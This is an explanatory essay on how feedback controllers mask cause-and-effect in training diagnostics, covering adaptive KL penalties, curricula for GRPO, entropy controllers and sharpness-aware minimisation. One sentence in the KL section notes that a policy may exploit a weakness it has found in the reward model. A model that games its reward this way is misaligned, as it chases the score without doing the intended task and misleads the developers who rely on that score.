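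On Friedman's account, the Fed kept inflation steady by using money's effect on prices. But someone with data on only money and inflation would see money growth more than double while inflation hardly moved, and might conclude that money doesn't affect prices.

Friedman was praising the Fed and did not discuss correlations, but the economist Nick Rowe did in a blog post that The American Prospect quotes. In his example, a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal position and the slope change but the speed doesn't, so it seems to the passenger that neither affects the speed.

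A plot of pedal position against speed would look the same, though, if the road were flat and the pedal disconnected, so a steady speed is not evidence that the pedal works. To tell the two cases apart, the passenger has to know about the hills or press the pedal.

### A worked example

Suppose a reading y is the sum of three things:

y = d + u + n

Here d is a slow disturbance, u is the controller's action, and n is noise that changes too fast for the controller to follow. The disturbance and the noise are independent, each with variance 1. Without control, u is zero and the correlation between y and d is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

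Now let a controller set u to −9 times the slow part of y. The slow part is d + u, and the only consistent solution is a slow part of 0.1d and an action of u = −0.9d. The reading becomes y = 0.1d + n, and its correlation with d falls to

0.1 / √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 0.10

The disturbance still has a coefficient of 1 in the first equation, so the mechanism is unchanged, but it is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding the correlation at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 13 independent measurements without control and about 790 with it.

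Regressing y on u gives a worse result, because the slope has the wrong sign. The covariance of the two is −0.09 and the variance of u is 0.81, so the slope is about −0.11. The true effect is +1, since raising u by 1 with everything else fixed would raise y by 1. The slope is negative because u is high exactly when d is low, and the tenth of d that the controller doesn't cancel then pulls y down a little. If the controller cancelled 99% of the disturbance, both the slope and the correlation between y and d would shrink to about 0.01 in size.

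The controller's action u has a correlation of −1 with the disturbance d, so an analyst who cannot measure d can work it out from u. A flat trace of the controlled variable y mostly shows where the set-point is.

A regression can still estimate the effects correctly if the logs contain the disturbance. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a short exercise about heating a house, shows that regressing indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and the heating setting recovers both effects, provided the control is slightly imprecise. In the example above, u is an exact multiple of d, so the regression could not separate their effects, but a small independent error in u would let it do so. In a training run, though, d might be the changing difficulty of the data or how strongly the reward pulls on the policy, and logs rarely record either.

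### Why more data does not help

Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means roughly that a cause is correlated with its effect. Kennaway (2015) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control systems violate this assumption, because a controller keeps adjusting its output until several causal paths cancel exactly and the correlation vanishes. On this argument, the cancellation is not the remarkable coincidence that defenders of faithfulness usually take it to be. Changing the system's parameters or collecting a longer record doesn't restore the correlations.

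Kennaway simulated a controller whose output O changes at a rate proportional to the error:

dO/dt = k(R − P), with P = O + D

P is the controlled variable, R its set-point and D a slowly varying disturbance. P is the sum of O and D, yet over 1,000 simulated seconds it had a correlation of only 0.002 with O and 0.043 with D. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero for series this smooth. O and D had a correlation of −0.999, although neither acts on the other except through P.

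This simulation contains no noise, so the reason differs from the one in the worked example, where y would correlate perfectly with d if n were zero. Kennaway's controller integrates, so its output O is a running total of past errors. With a set-point of zero, P is therefore proportional to the rate of change of O. Over a long run, a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change, just as a sine wave has none with a cosine.

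Partial knowledge of the disturbance doesn't help much. Kennaway split D into a measured part with 90% of the variance and an unmeasured part with the rest. The sum of O and the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with P, because the unmeasured part had a standard deviation of 0.32, while the controller had reduced P's to 0.05.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that self-regulating systems are the most widespread exception to faithfulness but denies that they prevent causal inference. A model of how the system settles and a model of how it behaves once settled can each be correct on its own time scale. This is a reason to log training readings at every step, because an average over hundreds of steps hides the period before the controller reacts. Logging every step doesn't fully solve the problem, since the correlation between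 O and P was still zero when Kennaway made the disturbance vary ten times faster than the controller could respond.

Kennaway recommends intervening instead, using the Test for the Controlled Variable. An experimenter applies a disturbance that ought to move some variable. If the variable hardly moves, a controller may be at work, and whatever moved in the opposite direction is probably its output. The test can also pick up things that aren't feedback controllers. For example, multiplying a loss by ten barely changes the size of Adam's updates, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This calculation has no set-point for the updates, but it produces the same pattern.

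Kennaway also describes a candle placed next to a room thermostat. The thermostat turns the heating down, and the rest of the room gets colder. A change in a controlled diagnostic's error has the same effect. If the reading is m = g + e and a controller holds m constant, then when the error e rises by 0.1, the controller lowers the underlying quantity g by 0.1, so the measurement error changes the model itself. The plot stays flat, whereas in open loop the reading would have risen by 0.1 and somebody might have noticed.

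### Measuring an effect under feedback

Engineers have faced this problem for decades, because they often need a model of a machine that they can't run without its controller. Enqvist lists the usual reasons in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping University: the machine may be unstable without control, an experiment may cost too much, or the feedback may be built in. Modeling a machine under these conditions is called closed-loop system identification. It is difficult mainly because the controller reacts to noise, so the machine's input is correlated with past noise. Several methods that work well without feedback then give biased estimates, no matter how much data is collected.

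A loop without delays shows what the bias looks like. Let

y = Gu + v and u = r − Fy

where G is the effect to be estimated, F the controller's gain, v the disturbance and r an independent test signal that the engineer adds to the controller's output. If R and V are the variances of r and v, the slope from regressing y on u is

(GR − FV) / (R + F²V)

Without a test signal, R is zero and the slope is −1/F, which doesn't depend on G. The worked example had a gain of 9 and a slope of −0.11, or −1/9, so the regression had measured the controller. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the same result for systems with dynamics, where the estimate approaches the negative inverse of the controller when the noise is large compared with the external signal.

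Adding a test signal to the worked example moves the slope towards the true value of 1, but only gradually. With a variance of 9 the slope is exactly zero, and with a variance of 25 it is 0.15. To remove the bias, the engineer has to use the test signal in the calculation as well:

estimate of G = cov(y, r) / cov(u, r)

Because r is independent of the disturbance, the disturbance drops out of both covariances on average, and the ratio is G whatever the controller does. Statisticians call a signal used this way an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses the known part of the input as an instrumental variable to remove the bias that feedback causes in ordinary least squares.

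Adding a test signal causes some disruption. *Conferencia Daniel Rivera* describes a test on a refinery column in which engineers added a signal to the set-point for the fuel gas flow while a controller kept regulating the temperature at the bottom. Rivera warns that control action introduces further bias by "eating away" at the test signal. In the worked example, only a tenth of the signal reaches u and y. Estimating G with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 20,000 independent measurements when the test signal has a variance of 1. Raising that variance to 25 reduces the number to about 800 but increases the variance of y from 1.01 to 1.26. *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures* (Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein, 2018) describes the same trade-off between accurate estimates and good control.

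An analyst can also work from inputs and outputs alone, but Enqvist requires that the data vary enough and that the model be flexible enough to describe both the machine and its noise. For nonlinear systems, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that fitting the response to an external test signal greatly reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

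Although neural network training is nonlinear, a developer could still estimate a controlled coefficient's effect near its current value by multiplying the coefficient by a small random factor every few dozen steps, logging the factors, and comparing them with later readings. The comparison would have to allow for the delay before a change in the coefficient affects the readings.

### The adaptive KL controller

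Reinforcement learning from human preferences had an automatic controller from early on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They used the usual objective, which is the score r from a model of human preferences minus β times the KL divergence of the policy π from the original model ρ. A KL of 6 nats (natural-logarithm units) means that a typical continuation from the policy is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable under the policy as under the original model.

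The team noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up with quite different values of KL, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target for KL and let β vary. The controller first estimates KL and computes the relative error:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × error. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the value for the descriptive style. At a KL of 6.6, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats, the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 3 nats, β falls by 2%. A higher β brings KL down over the following updates. β can grow by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. A run of two million continuations in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 batches, so the controller has time to make very large changes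 to β if it acts once per batch.

Like the controller in Kennaway's simulation, this one integrates the error. Each update changes log β by about a tenth of the current error, so log β is a running total of past errors. Once β settles into fluctuating around a stable level, KL and log β should be almost uncorrelated, even though β strongly affects KL. A developer who plotted KL against log β could easily conclude that the penalty has no effect.

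A slow trend would barely show in the KL plot. Suppose the reward's pull on the policy keeps strengthening, so that β has to grow by 0.5% per update to offset it. That growth requires a constant error of 0.05, which puts KL at 6.3 nats instead of the target of 6. Over 500 updates, KL stays at 6.3 while β rises twelvefold.

The value of β also has a fairly exact meaning. For a passage x and a continuation y, Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy at a fixed β:

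π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

At this optimum, a small increase in KL raises expected reward by β per nat, because otherwise the policy could improve by moving closer to the original model or further from it. When a controller fixes KL, the β it settles on therefore measures how much reward the policy could still gain per extra nat. The team scaled r to have a variance of 1 under the original model. If the scores were normally distributed, β would be 1/√(2 × KL), or about 0.29 at 6 nats and 0.22 at 10 nats. A much higher β at 6 nats would mean that the policy could gain unusually large amounts of reward per nat there. The cause might be a long tail of good answers or a weakness in the reward model that the policy had found, and β can't show which.

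Interpreting β also requires caution. Doubling all the scores doubles β and leaves the best policy unchanged, so β is comparable between runs only if they use the same reward scale. The formula also assumes that the policy is optimal, and Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap from the optimum after two million continuations. Still, β varies with how strongly the reward pulls on the policy, while KL under control mostly reflects the chosen target.

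In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to drop partway through a run with an adaptive KL controller. According to the paper, the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty grew large enough to dominate the reward. A developer who saw only the reward curve might have blamed the reward model or the learning rate, but one who also plotted the penalty would have had reason to suspect the controller.

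With a fixed coefficient, KL can vary and is again the informative reading. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values of 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarisation tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) tuned the coefficient as a constant, and human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Adaptive coefficients have also become more fine-grained. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate coefficient for each training example, so logging only the average would lose much of the information about control effort. Controllers that keep policy entropy within a set range raise the same issue.

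### A curriculum that responds to the model

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, built a controller that chooses the difficulty of the training problems. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, so it gets no signal from the reward if all are right or all are wrong. With four responses per prompt, as in this study, a mix of right and wrong responses occurs 88% of the time at a 50% success rate but only 19% of the time at a 5% success rate. A curriculum that moves from easy to hard problems should therefore help if it moves at the right speed.

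The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine two to five given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model was a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. Every 100 steps, the controller measured accuracy on 100 held-out problems at each of the four difficulty levels and then adjusted two settings:

- **Pace** determines how far the centre of the curriculum has moved towards hard problems. The controller speeds up when accuracy exceeds an upper threshold for a level and slows down when it falls below a lower one.
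- **Spread** determines how widely the curriculum samples around its centre. The controller widens it when accuracy on the two easiest levels drops below its previous best.

Both settings drift back to a reference value of 0.5 when there is nothing to correct. Pant and colleagues compared this controller with a fixed schedule, which keeps both settings at 0.5, and with plain GRPO. The final accuracies, averaged over the four levels, were:

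| Seed | Plain GRPO | Fixed schedule | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Mean | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

The closed loop beat the fixed schedule on all four seeds, by 7.5 points on average. Seed 43 accounts for more than half of this gain, and without it the average is 4.3 points. Seed 42 gained only 1.3 points, although the team had used it to calibrate the controller. Pant and colleagues rightly don't claim statistical significance, given only four seeds with such different results. Plain GRPO collapsed to 7.7% on two seeds. Both curricula avoided this, including the fixed schedule, which uses no feedback.

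The controller's settings show differences between the runs that a final score would not explain. On seeds 42, 43 and 1, the model got ahead of schedule and the pace exponent fell from 0.5 to about 0.35–0.40 (lower means faster progress). On seed 44, accuracy on three-number problems stayed low, but the pace exponent still returned to roughly 0.5. The spread widened to about 0.63 because the model was forgetting easier problems.

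The controller has a dead zone. On three-number problems, it does nothing for any accuracy between 10% and 30%, so its setting can stay neutral even when the model is learning quite poorly. Seed 44, for example, would have seemed exactly on schedule to someone who looked only at pace. The controller also has limits, including a minimum exponent of 0.35. At that limit, a model slightly ahead of schedule and one far ahead would produce the same trace. The controller's effort is therefore informative only while it is free to move and is reacting.

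The spread also shows how feedback can make comparisons between runs misleading. The seed with the widest spread had the lowest closed-loop accuracy, but the controller widened the spread because the model was already doing badly. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that widening hurts accuracy. Testing the effect of the spread requires changing it independently of the model's progress.

Pant and colleagues tried this on seed 43, locking the spread at 0.5 and leaving the pace free, and accuracy fell from 58.9% to 26.2%. The drop is weaker evidence that adjusting the spread matters than it appears, because they chose this seed after seeing in the controller's traces that it had the largest movements. They also didn't run a version with the pace locked and the spread free, and they say the test doesn't establish the average contribution of either setting.

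There is further reason for doubt. On this seed the spread had stayed near 0.5 anyway, widening only modestly, so locking it was a small change, yet it had an effect of 33 points. The fixed schedule, which locks both settings, scored 41.9% on the same seed, well above the version with only the spread locked. Perhaps a fast pace is harmful without a wider spread, but the runs are so unstable that a single rerun could plausibly differ by this much by chance. Repeating the locked run several times would help, as would a placebo control in which the spread varies at random by similar amounts.

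### Checking a quantity outside the loop

A controlled reading is also a weak measure of success, because the controller works directly to improve it. In *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026), a language model reads the logs of a training run and adjusts settings within limits. One test provoked overfitting by training a small model on 2,000 stories instead of 20,000. With fixed settings, the validation loss ended at 1.97, averaged over three seeds, and with the manager at 0.90. The manager's inputs included recent evaluations, so the validation loss was part of the control loop. The settings again show that the manager was countering overfitting, since it raised dropout to 0.20 and weight decay to 0.029, both standard measures against it.

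*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* describes a controller that keeps or rolls back each proposed training step. It rejects a step if the average loss on 16 fixed held-out examples exceeds the moving average of that loss over earlier accepted steps by more than a tolerance ε. In each 250-step test run, the experimenter multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120. Across 20 seeds of an image classifier, the loss on the 16 examples jumped without the controller and recovered slowly and unevenly. With the controller, the loss peaked lower and recovered faster.

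That result is partly true by construction, because the controller rejects any step that raises this loss too much. The loss could still rise slowly, since the moving average follows the accepted steps. The paper's bound allows a rise of ε per step, or 250ε over the whole run. The rollbacks are more informative. They clustered shortly after the gradients exploded and were rare at other times, so the controller was reacting to a specific event rather than constantly keeping the run stable.

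The outside check used the overall size of the model's parameters, which the controller neither measures nor targets. Without control, this size rose after the disturbance and stayed high. With control, it returned to values typical of normal training. This is better evidence than the loss on the 16 examples, but it is not independent of the controller, because a rollback restores the saved parameters exactly and therefore restores their size, whether or not the model is good. The check does show that the steps the controller accepted during the disturbance did not leave the parameters permanently larger. The error rate on a few thousand fresh images would have been a stronger test of the classifier, because no rollback rule guarantees a low error rate.

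## Policy entropy and sharpness as control signals

Researchers first plotted policy entropy and sharpness during training, and later began to control them. They raise or maintain entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, to keep the model exploring. They lower sharpness, the curvature of the loss, to help a network generalise to data it has not trained on. Some of these interventions work, but often for a different reason than researchers expected.

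### Entropy collapse

Policy entropy is zero if one token has all the probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it can reach ln 150,000, or about 11.9, when every token is equally likely. High-entropy positions in a response often coincide with branching points in the reasoning, according to *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026).

Most recent work on entropy concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Entropy often falls early and steeply in these runs, which researchers call entropy collapse. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that a model trained with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training.

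Each update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. This narrows the model's distribution if those responses were already likely and flattens it if they were unlikely. For example, two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Reinforcing the likely one to 95% lowers entropy to 0.20, while reinforcing the unlikely one to 20% raises it to 0.50. A good pre-trained model already tends towards correct answers, so these updates usually lower entropy. This is the main reason entropy falls, and it means some loss is a normal part of learning.

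Researchers read a collapse in entropy as lost exploration because training can only reinforce answers the model still produces. A common symptom is that pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, rises while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, falls. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 20% of the time. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@8 is 83%. If training makes it always solve 30 problems and never the other 70, both numbers become 30%. The model then produces no correct answers to those 70 problems for training to reinforce.

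Petrenko and colleagues tested this interpretation more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths and then on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model operates simulated apps, and also tried the reverse order. Models trained with GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, learned poorly in the second stage, while models trained with methods that preserved entropy kept improving. This result held when averaged over three seeds, but those methods also differ from GRPO in other ways that could have contributed to it.

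Entropy can also fall because of a numerical fault. GRPO and related methods limit how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Common software rounds log-probabilities to a low-precision 16-bit format before computing this ratio. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the rounding errors inflate the ratio on average. Increases in probability then reach their limit too early and decreases too late, which suppresses unlikely tokens. When Petrenko and colleagues fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise format, one method's entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They suggest that some reported collapses were artefacts of numerical precision. An entropy controller would have compensated for this fault, and only its coefficient would have shown the problem.

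### Bonuses and targets

The traditional remedy is the entropy bonus, which changes the objective from J_task to J_task + βH, where H is the average entropy. The bonus has no target level, so it keeps pushing entropy up, however high it already is. Petrenko and colleagues object that a fixed β also does not adjust as entropy changes during a run.

Their alternative, REPO, uses the entropy H₀ at the first iteration as a set-point and adjusts a coefficient ζ at every iteration:

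ζ ← 2ζ if H < H₀, and ζ ← ζ/2 if H > H₀

When ζ becomes very small, the controller flips its sign so that it can also push entropy down. In one version, ζ changes the advantage A of each token, which is the reward relative to the average for that prompt:

A′ = A − ζ|A| (log π − average log π)

Suppose ζ is 0.05, the maximum in this version, and a token's log-probability is 3 below average, which makes it about 20 times less likely than usual. The token's advantage grows by 15% if the response is correct, and its penalty shrinks by 15% if the response is wrong. ζ can double at each iteration, so the controller can go from almost no effect at 0.001 to full strength in six iterations.

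A second controller, ADAPO, adjusts the upper limit on probability increases instead of the advantages. It multiplies this limit by 1.05 when entropy is too low and by 0.95 when entropy is too high, keeping the limit between 20% and 32%.

### The run that exploded at step 40

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* that a slightly excessive entropy bonus can make a model's entropy explode. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001. They then gave the model whose entropy had exploded a competition problem and compared its output with the original model's.

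The original model put almost all its probability for the first token on a few sensible words. After the explosion, the distribution was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and many of the most likely tokens were meaningless. Within a response, the original model's entropy was high at a few words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "Once" or "Then", and low at most others. The exploded model's entropy was extremely high almost everywhere, but its text was largely incoherent, so it was not exploring mathematics in any useful sense.

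Because the vocabulary is so large, moving a little probability onto junk tokens can raise entropy a lot. Suppose one token has all the probability, and training moves 10% of it evenly onto 150,000 others. Entropy rises from 0 to about 1.5, while an even choice between four sensible continuations would give only ln 4, or about 1.4. If training moves just 1%, entropy reaches 0.18, which would look harmless on a plot, but the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a stray one is about 1 in 23,000. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one error also makes others more likely, since a strange token makes the model less certain about what should follow it.

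This is an unusually clear case of entropy rising without a rise in exploration. The bonus increased entropy, as its formula rewards, and entropy was computed correctly. The mistake was to treat entropy as a measure of exploration outside the range in which the two had been correlated.

### Whether entropy causes performance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Exploration vs Exploitation* whether entropy directly affects accuracy. In earlier work, many researchers had tried to prevent entropy collapse, while others had deliberately minimised entropy and reported better reasoning.

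In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, a coin flip decided the reward for each response, so rewards contained no information about correctness. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell throughout training with the usual limit on probability changes and rose without it. Accuracy on the maths test MATH500 could improve in either case. On harder training problems, the same model's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, and in another example training ended with a low-entropy policy that was no better. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

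That conclusion seems right, but the experiment doesn't isolate entropy because the limit also reduces the size of updates. Removing the limit can destabilise a run. Without it, a distilled Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150. Entropy's effect may also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues propose that narrowing the distribution helps when a model already favours correct answers and hurts when it favours wrong ones.

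Entropy can be the same in these cases. For example, suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer to a problem when it fails. The entropy over the two answers is 0.67 nats for both problems. If training drives entropy to zero by making the likelier answer certain, accuracy rises to 100% on the first problem and falls to zero on the second.

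*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reaches a similar result without coin flips. In a sweep of training settings for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning performance did not rise or fall steadily with average entropy. A fuller comparison at two model sizes led to the same conclusion, and the best method depended on model size and the metric. The paper also points out that average token entropy is not the entropy of complete responses. A model might vary its wording a lot and still use the same solution every time.

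Petrenko and colleagues report that checkpoints that had accumulated more entropy over training tended to have higher test accuracy, especially on AppWorld. But entropy is never negative, so its running total can only grow as a run gets longer, and accuracy usually grows too. Part of this correlation must therefore come from the length of training, so comparisons between training methods are better evidence.

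*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a clear counterexample to equating entropy with exploration, though it uses the entropy of visited states instead of tokens. An agent is in one of two possible worlds and can choose TEST or RANDOM. TEST has less entropy, but it leads to a state that reveals which world the agent is in. Every policy that maximises entropy ends up in a state chosen, in effect, by a fair coin, so the agent learns nothing about which world it is in.

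### Steering where entropy goes

If the total can mislead, one response is to control which uncertainty training encourages. Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps with a method called SIREN:

1. At each position, keep only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p, and compute entropy within that set.
2. Along each response, keep only the positions where this entropy is highest.
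3. Average the result as H̄ and penalise its squared distance from its starting value H_a.

In the example with 10% of the probability on junk, a p of 0.9 would keep only the one sensible token. The entropy within the set would be zero, so the junk would earn nothing. The objective becomes

J′ = J_task − β(H̄ − H_a)²

The penalty has the same gradient as an entropy bonus with coefficient 2β(H_a − H̄). This coefficient shrinks as entropy approaches its starting value and becomes negative above it, so the penalty itself acts as a feedback controller.

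On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.1% on single answers when trained with SIREN, compared with 44.5% with a well-tuned ordinary bonus and 44.2% with no bonus. With majority voting over several answers, the scores were 54.6%, 49.2% and 48.7%. The larger gain under majority voting is less certain than it looks, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score on either one by 3.3 points. On those two benchmarks combined, majority voting solved 21 problems with SIREN and 16 with the ordinary bonus.

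Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, changed how much correct and wrong answers count. In their simplest baseline, REINFORCE, every correct answer has a weight of +1 and every wrong one −1. If p is the share of correct answers to a problem, they replaced these with

correct: ((1 − p)/p)^β₊  wrong: −(p/(1 − p))^β₋

GRPO corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 for both. With one correct answer in eight, that answer then gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Gu and colleagues switched on each half separately, starting from REINFORCE, and in another test reversed each half of GRPO. For Qwen3-4B the results were:

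| Change | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give rare correct answers more weight | Higher than REINFORCE | 53.7% → 55.3% |
| Give rare wrong answers more weight | Lower than REINFORCE | 53.7% → 54.5% |
| Reverse GRPO's weighting of wrong answers | Higher than GRPO | Worse than GRPO |
| Reverse GRPO's weighting of correct answers | Lower than GRPO | Worse than GRPO |

Accuracy therefore improved in some cases and worsened in others, whether entropy rose or fell. Gu and colleagues call the uncertainty that accompanies successful answers productive and the uncertainty from failed ones noisy. These labels partly restate the results, since the team assigned them after seeing which changes helped. But the experiment does show that more entropy is not always better.

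They also added an ordinary entropy bonus to REINFORCE. Entropy rose as intended, but the share of problems on which every attempt failed stayed about the same. Giving rare correct answers more weight reduced that share. The team's final method sets the two exponents separately. It averaged 59.4% on five benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 56.5% with similar entropy. The best exponents were 0.9 and 0.4, and raising the second to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 56.6%. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that luck contributed to the best score.

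*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) changes the diagnostic to "effective entropy", which measures only the spread among answers that the verifier accepts, so varied wrong answers don't raise it. This tracks useful exploration more closely but depends on the same verifier as the reward, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can raise both. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates whether the update for each sampled token will raise or lower entropy and reweights advantages accordingly.

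### Where controlling entropy helped

Entropy control can still be useful. In the experiments of Petrenko and colleagues, REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modified, GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in probability, and its entropy sometimes grew uncontrollably without a controller. However, the best AppWorld result came from a method with no entropy controller. It made a single update per batch, used the more precise number format, and solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

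REPO's success also doesn't show that it worked by raising total entropy. REPO gives more weight to rare tokens in correct answers, much as Gu and colleagues gave more weight to rare correct answers. This weighting could help even if the resulting rise in entropy were a side effect. Testing this would require a run that reached the same entropy by another method, and Gu and colleagues' bonus experiment suggests that such a run would do worse.

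Controlling entropy also helped when training data were scarce. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, trained models on only 32 examples from medicine, physics or coding, together with 384 selected commonsense questions. They recorded the entropy at every token of each response and compared the curves. A response in the target subject earned an extra reward of 1 if its curve was closer to one from the commonsense questions than to any other from its own subject. This reward is as large as the one for a correct answer, so a wrong answer that earns it scores the same as a correct answer that doesn't.

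The method still worked well in most cases. Qwen3-4B reached 47.0% in physics and 53.4% in coding, compared with 44.6% and 51.0% after ordinary training on 1,000 examples from the subject. Mixing in 384 commonsense questions gave 44.1% and 49.5%, so the general data alone did not account for the gain. In medicine, however, matching the entropy pattern of a broader subject could not replace medical knowledge. The same model scored 50.8%, compared with 56.7% from 1,000 examples, and a small Llama model scored 46.4%, compared with 63.9%.

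An entropy target taken from other responses or from the start of training has a clear advantage over a plain entropy bonus, because the model gains nothing by going all the way to a uniform distribution. The resulting junk text would also have the wrong entropy.

### Why flat minima looked better

A network's training loss depends on its parameters much as height depends on position in a landscape, and training looks for a low point. Near a minimum, moving a distance δ in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hδ². At δ = 0.1, the rise is 0.01 if h is 2 and 0.5 if h is 100. The second minimum is sharper. In a network the curvature differs between directions, and the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, describes it. Common measures of sharpness are the Hessian's largest eigenvalue λ_max, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace,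 which adds up the curvatures. Another is the worst rise in loss within a radius ρ:

S(θ) = max over |δ| ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) − L(θ)

At a minimum and for small ρ, this is about ½ρ²λ_max.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain the appeal of flat minima in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. The loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the loss on training data, so a point at the bottom of a wide valley should still have low loss after the shift, while one in a narrow valley may not. An older argument, based on description length, is that a flat minimum is simpler in one sense because it still works when its parameters are rounded coarsely, so it takes less information to write down. Experiments also seemed to support this view, since training with very large batches tended to give sharper minima and worse test results.

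### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, turned this idea into a training method. It minimises the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the current parameters:

minimise over θ: max over |δ| ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

This equals L(θ) + S(θ), the ordinary loss plus the sharpness with a coefficient of one. SAM therefore writes a diagnostic into the loss, though training never needs to compute the diagnostic as a separate number. Each step works as follows:

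1. Compute the gradient g at the current parameters θ.
2. Move uphill by ρ in that direction, to θ + ρg/|g|, which approximates the worst point nearby.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to θ and take the training step with this second gradient.

Suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²) and the parameters are at x = 0.01 and y = 1. The gradient is 1 in both directions, so plain gradient descent moves equally along x and y. With ρ = 0.05, SAM first increases both parameters by about 0.035. The gradient there is about 4.5 along x and 1.04 along y, so SAM's update is much larger in the sharply curved direction. In a network, where curvature changes from place to place, this should make narrow valleys harder to settle in. SAM needs a second gradient computation at each step.

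### The rescaling objection

Many sets of parameters can make a network compute the same function. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer by a positive number α and dividing the next by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling in 2017 to show that a flat minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing how well the network generalises.

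Training can lower sharpness without improving generalisation, even in a network with two parameters. Let the output be uvx and the loss ½(uv − 1)², so that every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum. At such a point the sharpness, λ_max, is u² + v², which is 2 for u = v = 1 and about 100 for u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both networks give the same output for every input, so moving from the second to the first along these minima reduces sharpness fiftyfold and leaves generalisation unchanged.

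Adaptive sharpness removes this problem by scaling each perturbation with the size of its parameter. In the example, it is 2 for both networks. But Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs drives both the usual loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing its predicted classes. They therefore also tested a version that first normalises the outputs.

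### The edge of stability

Gradient descent also controls sharpness automatically, without SAM or any other penalty. On a loss of ½hθ², where h is the sharpness, one step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.01 and h is 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step takes θ past the minimum but halves its distance from it. At h = 250 the factor is −1.5, and each step ends further away than the last. Training on this loss diverges when h is above 2/η, which is 200 here.

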